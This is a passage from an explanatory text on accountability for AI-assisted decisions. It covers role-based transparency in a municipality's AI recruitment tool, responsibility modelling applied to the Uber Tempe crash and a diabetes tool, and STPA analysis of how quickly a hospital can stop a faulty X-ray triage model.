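Brännström and colleagues list 24 questions that people in five roles need to ask about the municipality's recruitment. They derive the questions mainly from duties that existed before any AI tool, and they use the professional responsibilities of the people they interviewed as a stand-in for a full legal analysis. These are some of the questions, in slightly simplified form:

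| Role | Responsibility or right | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | To receive a fair assessment and be able to contest it | At what step did I drop out? What would have changed my result? |
| Recruiter | To assess candidates competently and equally | Does this candidate meet the criteria? What supports my assessment? |
| Hiring manager | To answer formally for the choice | Can I justify this candidate over the others? Can I take responsibility, given how we reached the decision? |
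| HR manager | To oversee equal treatment | Did staff apply the criteria consistently? |
| Appeals assessor | To review contested decisions | Did staff follow the procedure? Would the facts raised in the appeal have changed the decision? |

In the formal version, a role is a triple R = ⟨Q, S, V⟩. Q is the set of questions the person in that role legitimately needs to answer, S is what the person knows about how the process works, and V is what the person can see of actual cases. A recruiter may know from S that manual scoring exists, but she needs V to learn whether a particular candidate was scored manually. The system is transparent to a role only if S and V together are enough to answer every question in Q.

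The tool can therefore be transparent to one person and not to another. It collects a candidate's answers first and scores them separately. A rejected candidate remembers what she wrote and how the chat went, but she may imagine that an AI interviewer was forming an impression of her as they talked. An appeals assessor would know how the tool works and could read the score for each answer. Brännström and colleagues imagine an assessor who finds that hostile replies to questions 3 and 4 scored zero, but that highly competent replies to questions 5 to 20 also scored low. The assessor can explain the zeros but not the other scores, because the file shows neither the scoring route nor the reasoning behind the scores. A candidate may therefore be able to appeal even though nobody has enough information to decide the case.

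### Three ways to fit the tool into the process

The researchers compare three of the ways the municipality could integrate the tool. In all three, the same tool first removes candidates who fail a mandatory requirement. The arrangements differ in what happens to the remaining candidates.

| | Minimal | Assessment | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps the tool replaces | Application | Application and both initial scores | Application, both initial scores and the selection meeting |
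| Who or what excludes candidates before the interviews | Recruiter and hiring manager | Recruiter and hiring manager, starting from the tool's ranking | A threshold in the tool's ranking |
| Information behind the exclusion | CVs they have scored themselves, and their own impressions | The ranking and the scored templates | The ranking |
| Can the hiring manager take responsibility? | Yes | In principle, but only partly in an actual case | Not for candidates below the threshold; partly at best for those above it |

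With minimal integration, the tool collects applications and checks the mandatory requirements, but a low score from it does not exclude anyone. The recruiter and the hiring manager still score the remaining candidates and argue about them in the selection meeting. Their four-grade scores are crude, but this matters little because they can explain their reasoning in the meeting.

Under assessment integration, the participants still meet, but they have not scored anyone themselves, so the discussion is likely to start from the tool's ranking. They can accept the ranking without effort, but to challenge it they have to read the full scored template for each candidate. Brännström and colleagues expect this to encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with what a machine recommends. The hiring manager knows how the process works and could in principle answer for it, but she cannot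 fully establish how the scores in a given case were reached. The formal analysis does not address whether she has the time and skill to check them.

Full integration removes the selection meeting. Suppose 200 people apply, 20 fail a mandatory requirement, and the municipality interviews the 15 with the highest scores. The ranking excludes the other 165, and nobody at the municipality looks at their applications. The hiring manager uses her own judgment to choose among the 15, but she cannot reconsider any of the 165 or say whether a better candidate was among them. When she signs the appointment, she is approving a choice from 15 people, although the policy may say she chose from all 200 applicants.

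Brännström and colleagues say that full integration excludes these candidates on "AI judgment alone". But an outsourced evaluator may have scored a few of the 165, since manual scoring is part of the tool. People also chose the questions, the weights and the threshold, so human judgment affected all 165 before any of them applied. It would be more accurate to say that nobody judged them individually.

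Testing the tool in isolation would not show how the arrangements differ. If its scores were slightly unfair to some group, a fairness test would give the same result under every arrangement, because the tool does not change. But the unfairness could keep people from getting an interview under full integration, while it would exclude nobody under minimal integration. A test result is therefore useful only alongside a model of how the scores are used afterwards.

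The comparison does not always favour the human process. Before integration, the HR manager could not establish from the records how staff had reached a decision, because nobody had logged the meetings. The researchers rate that question as partly answerable under assessment integration. They give the same ratings, before and after integration, to the appeals assessor's question about whether staff had followed the procedure. Scores that are on file but hard to explain would replace human reasons that nobody wrote down, and an appeals assessor might well prefer the scores.

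The unlogged meetings and the undisclosed manual scoring caused many of the unanswered questions. After the assessment, the municipality introduced routines for recording informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates its human evaluators had scored. Each change helped several roles. This is probably the best evidence that the method is useful, because a list of complaints from five groups would not have shown their shared causes so clearly.

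### What the model cannot tell

The study covers one municipality, one tool and one kind of post. The researchers finished it before any integration, so the three arrangements are only designs. Nobody observed a selection meeting deferring to the ranking, and a determined hiring manager might read every scored template. The provider and the municipality were also unusually willing to cooperate. With an uncooperative provider, a mapper could draw far fewer steps, and more of the questions would lead to a channel that provides no information.

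A process can also depart from its model. If a hiring manager quietly lets friends through the selection meeting, the diagram will still show them passing the same test as everyone else. Brännström and colleagues suggest drawing such deviations as alternative paths and asking what information each would need. This works only for deviations the mapper already suspects. The friends' route requires the manager to know the candidates' names, so anonymous applications would make it harder to follow.

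The method also does not determine which questions are legitimate. Someone has to supply them from law, professional duties or the organisation's own rules, and the researchers report that many deployers struggle to say what they owe to whom. The method counts a question as answerable if the person has access to enough information, even if she cannot understand it. A favourable verdict therefore means that the hiring manager could take responsibility if she understood the information she has.

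### Criteria as decisions

The model of the tool begins when candidates arrive, but people make some of the most important judgments earlier. Staff write a requirement profile for the vacancy, and the municipality and the provider then turn it into the interview template. The template determines which questions the tool asks, which scoring method it applies to each answer and how much each score counts. According to Brännström and colleagues, the template mainly determines what the tool does at every stage.

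The weights can determine which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate scores 80 for leadership and 60 for budgeting, and another scores 60 and 80. If leadership counts for 60% and budgeting for 40%, the first candidate wins by 72 to 68. If the weights are swapped, the second wins by the same margin. The tool can score every answer correctly in both cases. Whoever chose the weights has decided which candidate the municipality prefers, possibly weeks before either applied.

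*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, a conceptual paper without data of its own, argues that when an organisation automates a decision, an executive may already have exercised authority over it by approving the objectives and thresholds. It therefore directs scrutiny to that policy and its exceptions, since nobody could personally approve every transaction. Under full integration, the person to question about the 165 excluded candidates is whoever approved the template and the threshold, and a diagram that began with the applications would omit that person.

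Criteria can also replace a judgment that someone thinks she is making. In a 2025 study, Brännström and colleagues interviewed two recruiters and a developer about a recruitment company's matching tool. The recruiters wrote job descriptions for the tool to compare with candidates' CVs, and thought they were setting the criteria for the search. They did not know that the tool discarded their description whenever the client had supplied one, so in those cases their work had no effect on the ranking.

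The developers of the same tool designed it to raise the scores of candidates who lived near the employer. This adjustment could disadvantage people from particular areas, and therefore particular social groups. The researchers recommended removing it, adapting it to each vacancy or testing its effects. The tool did not record the dates or length of previous jobs, so, unlike the payroll tool, it could not penalise a gap in employment, although a recruiter or client reading the same CV still could.

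Information can disappear between the people who form a judgment and the person who authorises it. The matching tool showed recruiters a ranked list without scores, so they could not tell whether the first and tenth candidates were far apart or almost level. *Executive Judgement* calls this kind of loss *qualification attrition*. In its example, analysts find with moderate confidence that an option performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. The executive may be told only that the option is optimal. Even if everyone involved summarised competently, the executive then approves something the analysts never claimed.

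### Control without choosing the criteria

In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that a person can fully control a decision without having exercised the judgment it depends on. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Walton runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. His example is a recruiter whose firm trains a system on its past hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". She can override any recommendation, and the firm can name her as the person who signed. But she never decided what counts as high performance, and she treats the ranking as evidence when it is a proposal about whom to value.

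Walton criticises *meaningful human control*, a standard that philosophers first developed for autonomous weapons. It requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour to be traceable to a person who understands it. Walton thinks a hiring system can meet both conditions while nobody takes ownership of its criteria. A defender of the standard could object that a system which repeats a biased idea of merit is not responding to the relevant reasons, and so fails the standard. Walton counters that this objection presupposes a better idea of merit, which someone has to choose and answer for. In his view, meaningful human control can't supply the reasons it checks a system against.

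Walton calls the missing element *authorship* and locates it at five points. People set the system's purpose and the standards for its output, usually once. For each decision, they then verify the output, decide to act on it and stand behind the result. They do not have to invent the standards. A doctor who uses AI to draft a clinical note relies on standards that her profession worked out and she accepted when she joined it. She checks the draft against what happened in the room and signs it. Walton calls this *adoption* and contrasts it with buying a tool that happens to contain a definition of merit.

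One objection is that this standard condemns much of ordinary working life, since managers were applying inherited criteria long before AI. Walton accepts that the failure is old, but says that fluent software makes it easier to commit and harder to notice. He gives no measurements to support this. His demand also seems excessive where nobody disputes the criteria. In another of his examples, an operator accepts a system's ranking of support tickets by how likely they are to escalate, without having decided how good a prediction must be before she acts on it. Little seems to be lost there. Authorship matters much more in hiring, where reasonable people disagree about what makes a good candidate and the criteria determine who gets the job.

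The municipality's interview template provides an occasion for adoption, because staff must meet the provider to choose questions and weights. They could also record who approved each one and why. A map can show that the meeting took place and who attended, but not whether anyone thought about the weights or simply accepted the provider's suggestions. Walton concedes that no design can force people to exercise judgment.

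The logistics firm held no such meeting about gaps in employment. Its personnel manager chose the cut-off of 60 and can be asked to defend it, but the nine-point deduction came with the tool. To adopt the deduction in Walton's sense, someone at the firm would have to ask what two years of caring for a parent shows about a person's ability to run a payroll, decide whether the gap should count, and put their name to the decision.

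## Who has which task and duty?

Nobody at the logistics firm asked whether a gap in employment should count against a payroll clerk, perhaps because nobody had been given the job of asking. A model of information flow shows the steps that take place, so it can easily omit a step that nobody was assigned. *Responsibility modelling* starts with the jobs instead. A responsibility model is a diagram that links actors to the tasks, decisions and outcomes they are responsible for, and labels each link with the sense of "responsible" that applies.

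*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), from the University of York, adapts the method to AI. It combines the four senses of responsibility that the York group takes from Hart with a notation that Russell Lock, Ian Sommerville and others published in 2009. It also uses a list of ways tasks can fail, such as "unassigned" and "duplicated", from a 2011 paper by Gordon Baxter and Sommerville. The earlier work covered the people who run conventional high-risk systems. The York version adds AI systems as actors and includes the people who build a system, because their decisions affect how much its operator has to cope with.

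### Actors, occurrences and links

Each responsibility link in the diagram means "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution such as a company or regulator. A link from an AI system can show only a cause or a task.

Porter and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of occurrence. People and institutions make decisions, take actions and omit to act. AI systems also do these three things, but in a looser sense, so the notation marks them with an asterisk. The seventh kind is a consequence, such as a collision or an injury. A reader who traces a harm back to an occurrence with an asterisk can see that any inquiry into blame has to continue until it reaches people. In the payroll case, the score of 54 is a decision with an asterisk, the recruiter's approval is a decision without one, and the lost chance of a job is a consequence.

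The diagram also contains *resources*, which are things that one actor produces or maintains and another may use, such as a score, a warning or a software library. Five types of link connect the elements:

- *responsible for*, with the sense written on the arrow;
- *uses*, where an actor relies on a resource or on the result of someone else's task;
- *subordinate to*, where one actor has power over another;
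- *acts as*, where one actor stands in for another;
- *association*, for any looser connection.

Ryan and colleagues added the "uses" link themselves, and their examples rely on it heavily. The recruiter uses the score, so a fault in the provider's scoring rules becomes a problem in his review, a connection that a list of job descriptions would not show.

### Testing each task

A team with a suitable mix of expertise should draw the model. For a medical system, it might include clinicians, software engineers, safety specialists and lawyers. They work through five steps:

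1. List the people, institutions and AI systems that build and run the system.
2. List what happens in operation, the resources it requires, and the legal duties and safety standards that apply.
3. Trace these back to the development tasks and resources behind them.
4. Draw the links and label each one.
5. Ask how each task could fail, work out the effect on safety, and add or reassign tasks where necessary.

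For the last step, Ryan and colleagues use *guidewords*, short prompts that make a team consider one kind of failure at a time. They borrowed the idea from hazard and operability studies, in which engineers at a chemical plant might ask what would happen if a process received "too much" of an ingredient. The examples below apply their guidewords to the payroll case, and some details are invented.

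| Guideword | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Someone does the task, but only in part | The provider tests for bias against women but not against carers |
| Misassigned | The task has gone to an unsuitable actor | The firm expects the recruiter to explain the scoring rules |
| Overloaded | The actor has too much to do | The recruiter has 36 seconds for each rejection |
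| Duplicated or conflicting | Two actors do the same or similar work, perhaps with different results | The personnel manager and a branch manager each set a cut-off |
| Missing | Nobody does the task | No one decides whether gaps should count for this job |
| Mistimed | The task happens too early, too late or out of order | The firm checks for unfair scores after the emails have gone out |
| Incorrect | Someone does the task wrongly | The recruiter approves last week's list |

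The team needs a standard for a fair task before it can call one misassigned or overloaded. It can use the York group's four criteria: a task should be clear, appropriate to the context, achievable and free of conflict with other duties. Taking over an autonomous vehicle instantly is not an achievable task for a person. An engineer who must deliver a product on time, even if it is not yet acceptably safe, has a task that conflicts with a moral or legal duty.

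### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo. A safety driver sat at the wheel to supervise the system and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object or a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the category changed, the system lost the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It determined that a collision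 was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard at that point if braking could only soften the impact, and relied on the driver to respond.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

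The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that three failings at Uber contributed: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers, and too little protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment, and Arizona's transport department had not adequately overseen the testing. The board ruled out other explanations, including the driver's experience, fatigue and the mechanical condition of the car.

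The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages over the accident. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and colleagues, 2023) sorts the findings by role to find out who had which duty. Ryan and colleagues updated the analysis after the criminal case ended. The table below combines the main entries from both versions.

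| Finding | Actor | Duty identified | Contributed? | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not watch the road | Safety driver | Legal duty; company training | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Did too little to monitor drivers' attention | Uber | None | Yes | Not tested |
| Analysed the risks too little | Uber | Good practice | Yes | Not tested |
| Suppressed emergency braking | Uber | Good practice | Yes | Not tested |
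| Switched off Volvo's automatic braking | Uber | Good practice | Yes | Not tested |
| Removed the second operator | Uber | Good practice | Yes | Not tested |
| Had a poor safety culture | Uber | Good practice | Yes | Not tested |
| Oversaw testing too little | Regulators and lawmakers | None available | Yes | None |
| Crossed outside a crosswalk | Pedestrian | Legal duty | Yes | None |
| Responded to the emergency | Emergency services | Legal duty | No | None |

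Uber's liability was not tested in court. Prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled the civil case with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to find out how civil liability works when an AI system is involved.

The full version of the table by Ryan Conmy and colleagues has 17 rows, of which 11 record a factor that contributed to the crash. Six of these factors belong to Uber, three to regulators and lawmakers, one to the driver and one to the pedestrian. These numbers do not measure fault, because an analyst could split Uber's conduct into three failures or ten, and Conmy and colleagues do not say how much each factor mattered. But an account of the crash that mentioned only the driver would omit most of what the investigators found.

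The column of duties shows that, where Uber contributed to the crash, the analysts found at most a standard of good practice and no specific legal duty. The driver had a legal duty to pay attention. She therefore had the most definite legal duty but the least influence over the design of the test, which may help to explain why only she was convicted. However, "None known" does not prove that Uber had no legal duty. A court might have found that it owed other road users a general duty of care, but because of the settlement, no court had to decide.

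### How risk reached the driver

Ryan and colleagues drew two diagrams of the case. The first shows the tasks before the crash. The driving system's task was to warn of a collision, the driver's was to monitor and intervene, and Uber's was to analyse the risks. The diagram shows Uber as subordinate to the regulator, although a safety assessment was voluntary. It also shows Uber as a single institution, because public documents do not identify the individuals who made its decisions.

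In the second diagram, a guideword in each box shows what went wrong. The warning becomes a late warning, and the risk analysis becomes an insufficient risk analysis. Some links that showed tasks now show causes, and a new link shows the driver's criminal liability for endangerment.

Uber's decisions affected the driver's task. The company did not manage the risk that its software would misclassify a pedestrian, and the warning came too late to help. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It had also removed the second operator. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the remaining driver, although a new tablet interface had made monitoring simpler. Uber could use recordings to review how its drivers behaved, but rarely did.

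Each of these choices left the driver with more to do or less help in doing it. Ryan Conmy and colleagues call this general pattern a transfer of risk, in which the way one actor performs a duty changes the danger that another must manage. On the four criteria, her task was clear enough, but it is doubtful that it was achievable, because it required one person to stay alert for long periods while a machine did nearly all the driving. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber should have expected it.

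The driver still had a real choice. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact if she had been watching the road. She was watching a television programme instead, which is more than a lapse of concentration. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent but object that she alone carried the criminal liability. They cite her case as an example of a *liability sink*, a person who absorbs legal blame for faults that others helped to create.

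One judgment in the second diagram seems wrong. Ryan and colleagues treat Uber as morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for the insufficient risk analysis. They argue that the failure was possibly not voluntary, because staff were under pressure to deliver, feared for the organisation's survival and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. This might excuse an engineer, but it is a weak excuse for Uber, the actor in the diagram, because its own managers could have relieved the pressure. The problem comes from drawing a whole company as one box, and separate boxes for directors and engineers would avoid it.

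### Roles that a safety diagram omits

Ryan Conmy and colleagues also compared their table with a *bow-tie*, a diagram that safety engineers use in rail and aviation. The dangerous event goes in the middle, with threats on the left and possible outcomes on the right. Barriers between them could prevent the event or reduce the harm. For Tempe, the threat was a pedestrian crossing a major road, and the barriers included object detection, braking and the driver.

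They chose the bow-tie because, unlike most such methods, it can record who is responsible for each barrier, but theirs listed only Uber, the driver and the emergency services. It left out regulators and the company directors who pressed for delivery. Analysts don't usually draw a barrier that does not exist, so there was no box for the missing oversight or second operator. The guideword "missing" is supposed to catch such omissions, but it works only if someone on the team thinks of a task that ought to exist, which is easier after an accident.

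Uber's changes after the crash filled several of the gaps. It put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available again. The NTSB recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require safety reports from companies that test on public roads, and that Arizona review a company's plans before granting a permit. In responsibility modelling terms, the first recommendation would turn a voluntary task into a legal duty, and the second would create a task that nobody had.

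All of this analysis benefits from hindsight, as Ryan and colleagues acknowledge. The investigators had already found the failures, and the diagram mainly organises them. When Ryan Conmy and colleagues wrote, the criminal case was still open, and they recorded the driver's legal duty to be attentive as "potentially" present. In the later table, after her guilty plea, the entry is "yes". The update is sensible, but it shows that the researchers used the method to record the legal result, not to predict it.

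Ryan and colleagues left Herzberg out of the diagrams because she had no task in running the system, though they concede that road users have some responsibilities and that other people whom a system affects might belong in a model. The table does include her, as someone who crossed illegally. The table and diagrams therefore record her contribution to the accident but not that she bore the greatest risk. A responsibility model would also omit the payroll applicant. A mapper can avoid this by adding everyone who could suffer harm, with or without a task, and linking them to the consequence that would affect them.

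### A diabetes tool before anything goes wrong

Finding problems in advance is a better test of the method. Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a tool they were developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. The tool uses recent test results to predict whether a patient has a high or low risk of developing a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, in the next six months. A clinician sees the prediction during a consultation and treats it as a second opinion. The tool also lists the features that most influenced the result, which might include body mass index for a prediction about high blood pressure.

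The first diagram runs from the people who supplied the training data to the patient. Unknown staff at different clinics had maintained the records behind that data over many years, so the diagram shows these staff as a group of unspecified size. It shows the suppliers of the software tools in the same way. The diagram includes the patient, but not Herzberg, because answering the clinician's questions counts as a role.

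The diagram showed one gap before the team applied any guidewords. It has a box for good practice in developing medical AI, but no actor is linked to the task of writing it. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration had only draft guidance, and the developer had no established standard to follow.

The team then considered how each task and resource might fail. Their published extract contains seven problems, which fall into four groups:

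| What could fail | Effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Software tools of unknown quality | Hidden bugs affect predictions | Assign someone to assess the tools |
| Training data with missing values or too few patients of some kinds | Poor predictions for those patients | The AI developer assesses the data and compensates where possible |
| Predictions that are wrong, inconsistent or in conflict with the clinician's view | The clinician may choose the wrong treatment | Consult the explanation, talk to the patient, follow up results, give priority to clinical expertise |
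| Explanations that add little insight | The clinician cannot tell whether to trust the prediction | Talk to the patient, give priority to clinical expertise |

Nobody had the task of checking the software tools, but the team could assign it before treating any patients. Checking the tools thoroughly will be hard because the source code may be unavailable and no one can test every possible combination of patient data.

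The remaining remedies depend largely on the clinician. A doctor who doubts a prediction should consult the explanation, but according to the same analysis it may be ambiguous, because some features can have a similar influence whether the predicted risk is high or low. If the explanation doesn't help, the remedy is clinical expertise, which the doctor already relied on before the tool was introduced. If these checks take three minutes of a ten-minute consultation, they use almost a third of the time with the patient. Ryan and colleagues recognise that their remedies could overload the clinician and that the tool may have increased the burden of risk it was meant to reduce.

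A team should therefore apply the guidewords again to the remedies. If a new task is not achievable, someone further upstream has to do more. For example, the developer could withhold predictions for patient groups that are rare in the training data. The published analysis does not include this second round.

The diabetes model also shows that a mapper has to define "accountable" carefully. In one path through the diagram, bad training data leads to a wrong treatment. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the AI developer would be morally responsible for the insufficient training, while the clinician would probably have to account for the treatment. They seem to be predicting whom people would blame. Under the conditions Porter and colleagues later set out, blaming the clinician would be fair only if the clinician could have foreseen the error and acted differently. "Accountable" can therefore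 mean either expected or deserved blame, and a finished diagram should specify which.

A team that finds an unassigned task in its own project has reasonable evidence that the method can help. The evidence would be stronger if the team had examined someone else's tool, whose weaknesses it did not already know. Ryan and colleagues offer expert and peer review as partial validation, and say they still need to show that their models have helped to identify and relieve real problems. They could check the model against an accident if one occurred, but causing one would be unethical.

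### Building a model in layers

The Tempe diagrams are hard to read because they mix causes, tasks and liability. Porter and colleagues use a fictional collision at sea to show how to add the senses of responsibility one at a time.

A crewless cargo ship is on course to hit a crewed vessel. Its remote operator, on shore, sees the danger but loses the connection before he can correct the course. The ship switches to autonomous control. Rain and salt have degraded its cameras, and the software fails to identify the other vessel in time. Several of the vessel's crew members die.

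The mapper first marks everything that contributed to the deaths, then adds tasks and duties, then possible legal liability, and finally moral responsibility. Each layer narrows or changes the list of actors, as two of them show:

| Layer | Remote operator | Ship's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sent no command to change course | Did not have the cameras properly maintained |
| Role | Had a duty to avoid collisions | Had a duty to maintain the ship |
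| Liability | Depends on whether he breached his duty | Depends on whether it breached its duty |
| Moral responsibility | Not for the missing command, since the connection had failed | Probably, since it could have maintained the cameras and foreseen the danger |

The operator still appears in the model. Porter and colleagues ask what else he could have done, and realise that he might have raised the alarm with the other crew. They add this as a new action, with a dashed line for possible responsibility. A mapper who had written only "operator: failed to prevent collision" would have blamed him for a collision he could not prevent and missed that he might have raised the alarm.

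The liability layer can also differ from the causal one for practical reasons. A lawyer for the families may find it very difficult to trace the software's failure to a particular person or company. Proving that someone neglected the cameras would be much easier, so the lawyer may base the claim on that, even if the software contributed just as much. Porter and colleagues invented the facts of their case, so they could decide any doubtful point. Investigators in a real inquiry would spend most of their effort establishing whether the cameras were dirty and who knew.

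### Would another team draw the same diagram?

The analyst who builds a responsibility model must decide, for example, whether to include the pedestrian, whether to divide a company into departments, and whether commercial pressure made a decision involuntary. Ryan and colleagues warn that judgments about moral responsibility may be highly subjective. Neither they nor Porter and colleagues report giving the same case to separate teams and comparing the results, so their papers don't show how much a diagram depends on who drew it.

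Such a test would be fairly simple to design. Several teams could receive documents from a project a year before a known accident, with names removed, and mark the tasks that seemed missing or overloaded. The organisers would compare the teams' answers with one another and with the findings of the later investigation. A second group could use an ordinary checklist instead, to find out whether the diagram adds anything. Until someone runs such a test, the guidewords deserve more confidence than the moral labels, because two teams can disagree about blame and still agree that nobody has checked the software tools.

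Porter and colleagues mention Ryan and others' later application, in 2025, to the risk of bias from a machine-learning model, but omit it from their reference list.

### Comparison with a RACI chart

Many organisations already assign tasks with a *RACI chart*, a table in which each row is a task and each column is a person or team. The letters mean responsible (does the work), accountable (owns the result), consulted (gives advice beforehand) and informed (hears about it). By convention, each task has exactly one A. The logistics firm's chart might look like this:

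| Task | Recruiter | Personnel manager | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the deduction for gaps | | | R, A |
| Set the cut-off | C | R, A | I |
| Approve rejections | R | A | |

A RACI chart is quick to make and anyone can read it. Its rule of one A per task also makes people decide who must see that each task gets done. A York diagram doesn't require that decision, since it can link five actors to the same task without showing which of them has this duty. For a small deployment with little potential for harm, a RACI chart may be enough.

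This chart leaves out most of what went wrong, although it looks complete. It doesn't show that the recruiter depends on a score he cannot check, or that he has 36 seconds for each one. The tool has no column, so the chart has no place for its output. "Accountable" here means owning the task within the working arrangement. It does not give anyone outside that arrangement a right to an explanation, and the applicant cannot learn from the chart whom to ask for one.

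The guidewords can make up for some of this without a new diagram. If the personnel manager asked of each row in the chart what might be insufficient, overloaded or missing, they would notice the recruiter's workload at once. They might also notice that no row covers deciding whether the deduction suits a payroll job. The firm could add that row and give the personnel manager the A. The task would then have an owner but would not yet be achievable, because the provider has not explained the deduction and is the only one who can change it.

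## Who can stop or change the system?

Someone assigned to stop or change an AI system may still lack the power to do it. Their authority is effective only if their orders can reach the software in time to prevent harm. They also need information from the system, because nobody orders a stop until they learn that something is wrong.

Safety engineers map both paths with *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents at MIT. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that older methods look for the component that failed, but many accidents happen when every component works. For example, an anti-theft device in rental cars once brought car ferries in Washington state to a standstill because it disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars on a ferry do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss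 of Control* (2025) similarly argues that an AI model can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. A *controller*, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, sends orders to whatever is below it and receives feedback from it. A *control structure* is a diagram of these loops, from the regulator or legislature down to the machine.

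### Losses and hazards

Suppose a hospital takes 300 chest X-rays a day, and a diagnostic model sets the order in which radiologists read them. The model runs on its vendor's computers and moves X-rays that seem to show a collapsed lung to the front of the queue. On Monday morning the vendor updates the model, which then starts to miss collapsed lungs on images from the hospital's portable scanners.

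The analyst first lists the *losses*, meaning anything the stakeholders find unacceptable to lose. Here they include a patient's life and the radiologists' time. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "an X-ray showing a collapsed lung waits more than 60 minutes for a reading". "The model misses a case" is a poor description of a hazard because it names one cause and draws attention away from others, such as a network fault.

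Inverting the hazard gives the *constraint* that a radiologist must read every such X-ray within 60 minutes. A second constraint covers what must happen if the first is violated. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a similar pair for advanced AI. Safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities, and if the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Someone needs the power to make those changes, so the next step is to draw the control structure.

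### From the legislature to the model

The hospital's control structure might contain these controllers:

| Controller | Orders it can give | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws on medical devices | The regulator's reports |
| Regulator | Restrict or withdraw the product | Incident reports from the vendor and hospitals |
| Vendor | Update, restore or switch off the model | Hospitals' error reports, its own tests |
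| Medical director | Suspend the model's use in the hospital | Reports from the head of radiology |
| Head of radiology | Assign staff and set working rules | Missed cases, waiting times |
| Radiologist | Read an X-ray out of turn | The image and the patient's notes |
| Model | Put X-rays in order | The images |

An STPA diagram places each controller immediately above those it has authority over. The vendor and the hospital would appear side by side, since neither commands the other. The diagram would also show each controller's *process model*, its beliefs about what it controls. For example, the medical director may believe that the model still performs as well as it did before Monday.

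The model counts as a controller because the radiologists normally take the next X-ray on its list. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found that the same tool can change position in the diagram. They studied an alert that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. The alert is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but it controls their decisions if the hospital requires them to follow it, even if official documents still call it decision support.

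### Four ways a stop order can be unsafe

The third step is to examine each order for ways it could cause a hazard. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four, which apply as follows to an order to suspend the ranking:

| Problem with the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The model misses collapsed lungs and stays in use |
| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | The director suspends the ranking on a night with too few radiologists |
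| It comes too early or too late | The director acts two days after the first missed case |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The hospital resumes the ranking before the vendor has fixed the fault |

The second row is easy to overlook, but the hospital can stop the model safely only if it has the staff to work without it. Suppose 12 X-rays arrive each hour at night, and each radiologist can read five. Three radiologists can keep up, but the hospital cut the shift to two after it bought the model. Without the ranking, the queue grows by two an hour, and after six hours a new X-ray has 12 ahead of it and waits 72 minutes.

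Finally, the analyst looks for causes. A controller may give an unsafe order, or fail to give one that is needed, because its feedback is wrong or missing. It may also give a safe order that nobody carries out properly, for example because the vendor's help desk treats a request to suspend the model as a routine query. Each cause leads to a new requirement, such as a separate telephone line for urgent stops.

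### Forty-two hours to stop a model

Since an order can come too late, the hospital should estimate the delay at every link. Its first estimate might look like this:

| Link | Hours |
|---|---|
| After the update, a radiologist notices a second missed case | 20 |
| The radiologist reaches the head of radiology | 2 |
| The head of radiology reaches the medical director, who alone may suspend the tool | 5 |
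| The director reaches the vendor's help desk | 1 |
| The help desk finds an engineer who may switch off the ranking | 12 |
| The engineer checks the request and switches it off | 2 |
| **Total** | **42** |

In 42 hours, 525 X-rays pass through the queue. Nobody disputes the director's authority, but her order takes 15 hours to have any effect. The hospital could install a switch in its own software that returns the queue to order of arrival, and let the head of radiology use it without asking permission. That would reduce the last 20 hours to a few minutes.

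A switch does not shorten the other 22 hours, which are due to slow feedback. The hospital could resubmit X-rays with confirmed collapsed lungs every four hours, including some from portable scanners, just as the logistics firm could resubmit old applications. If the results went directly to the head of radiology, she would learn of a serious decline within about four hours, after about 50 X-rays.

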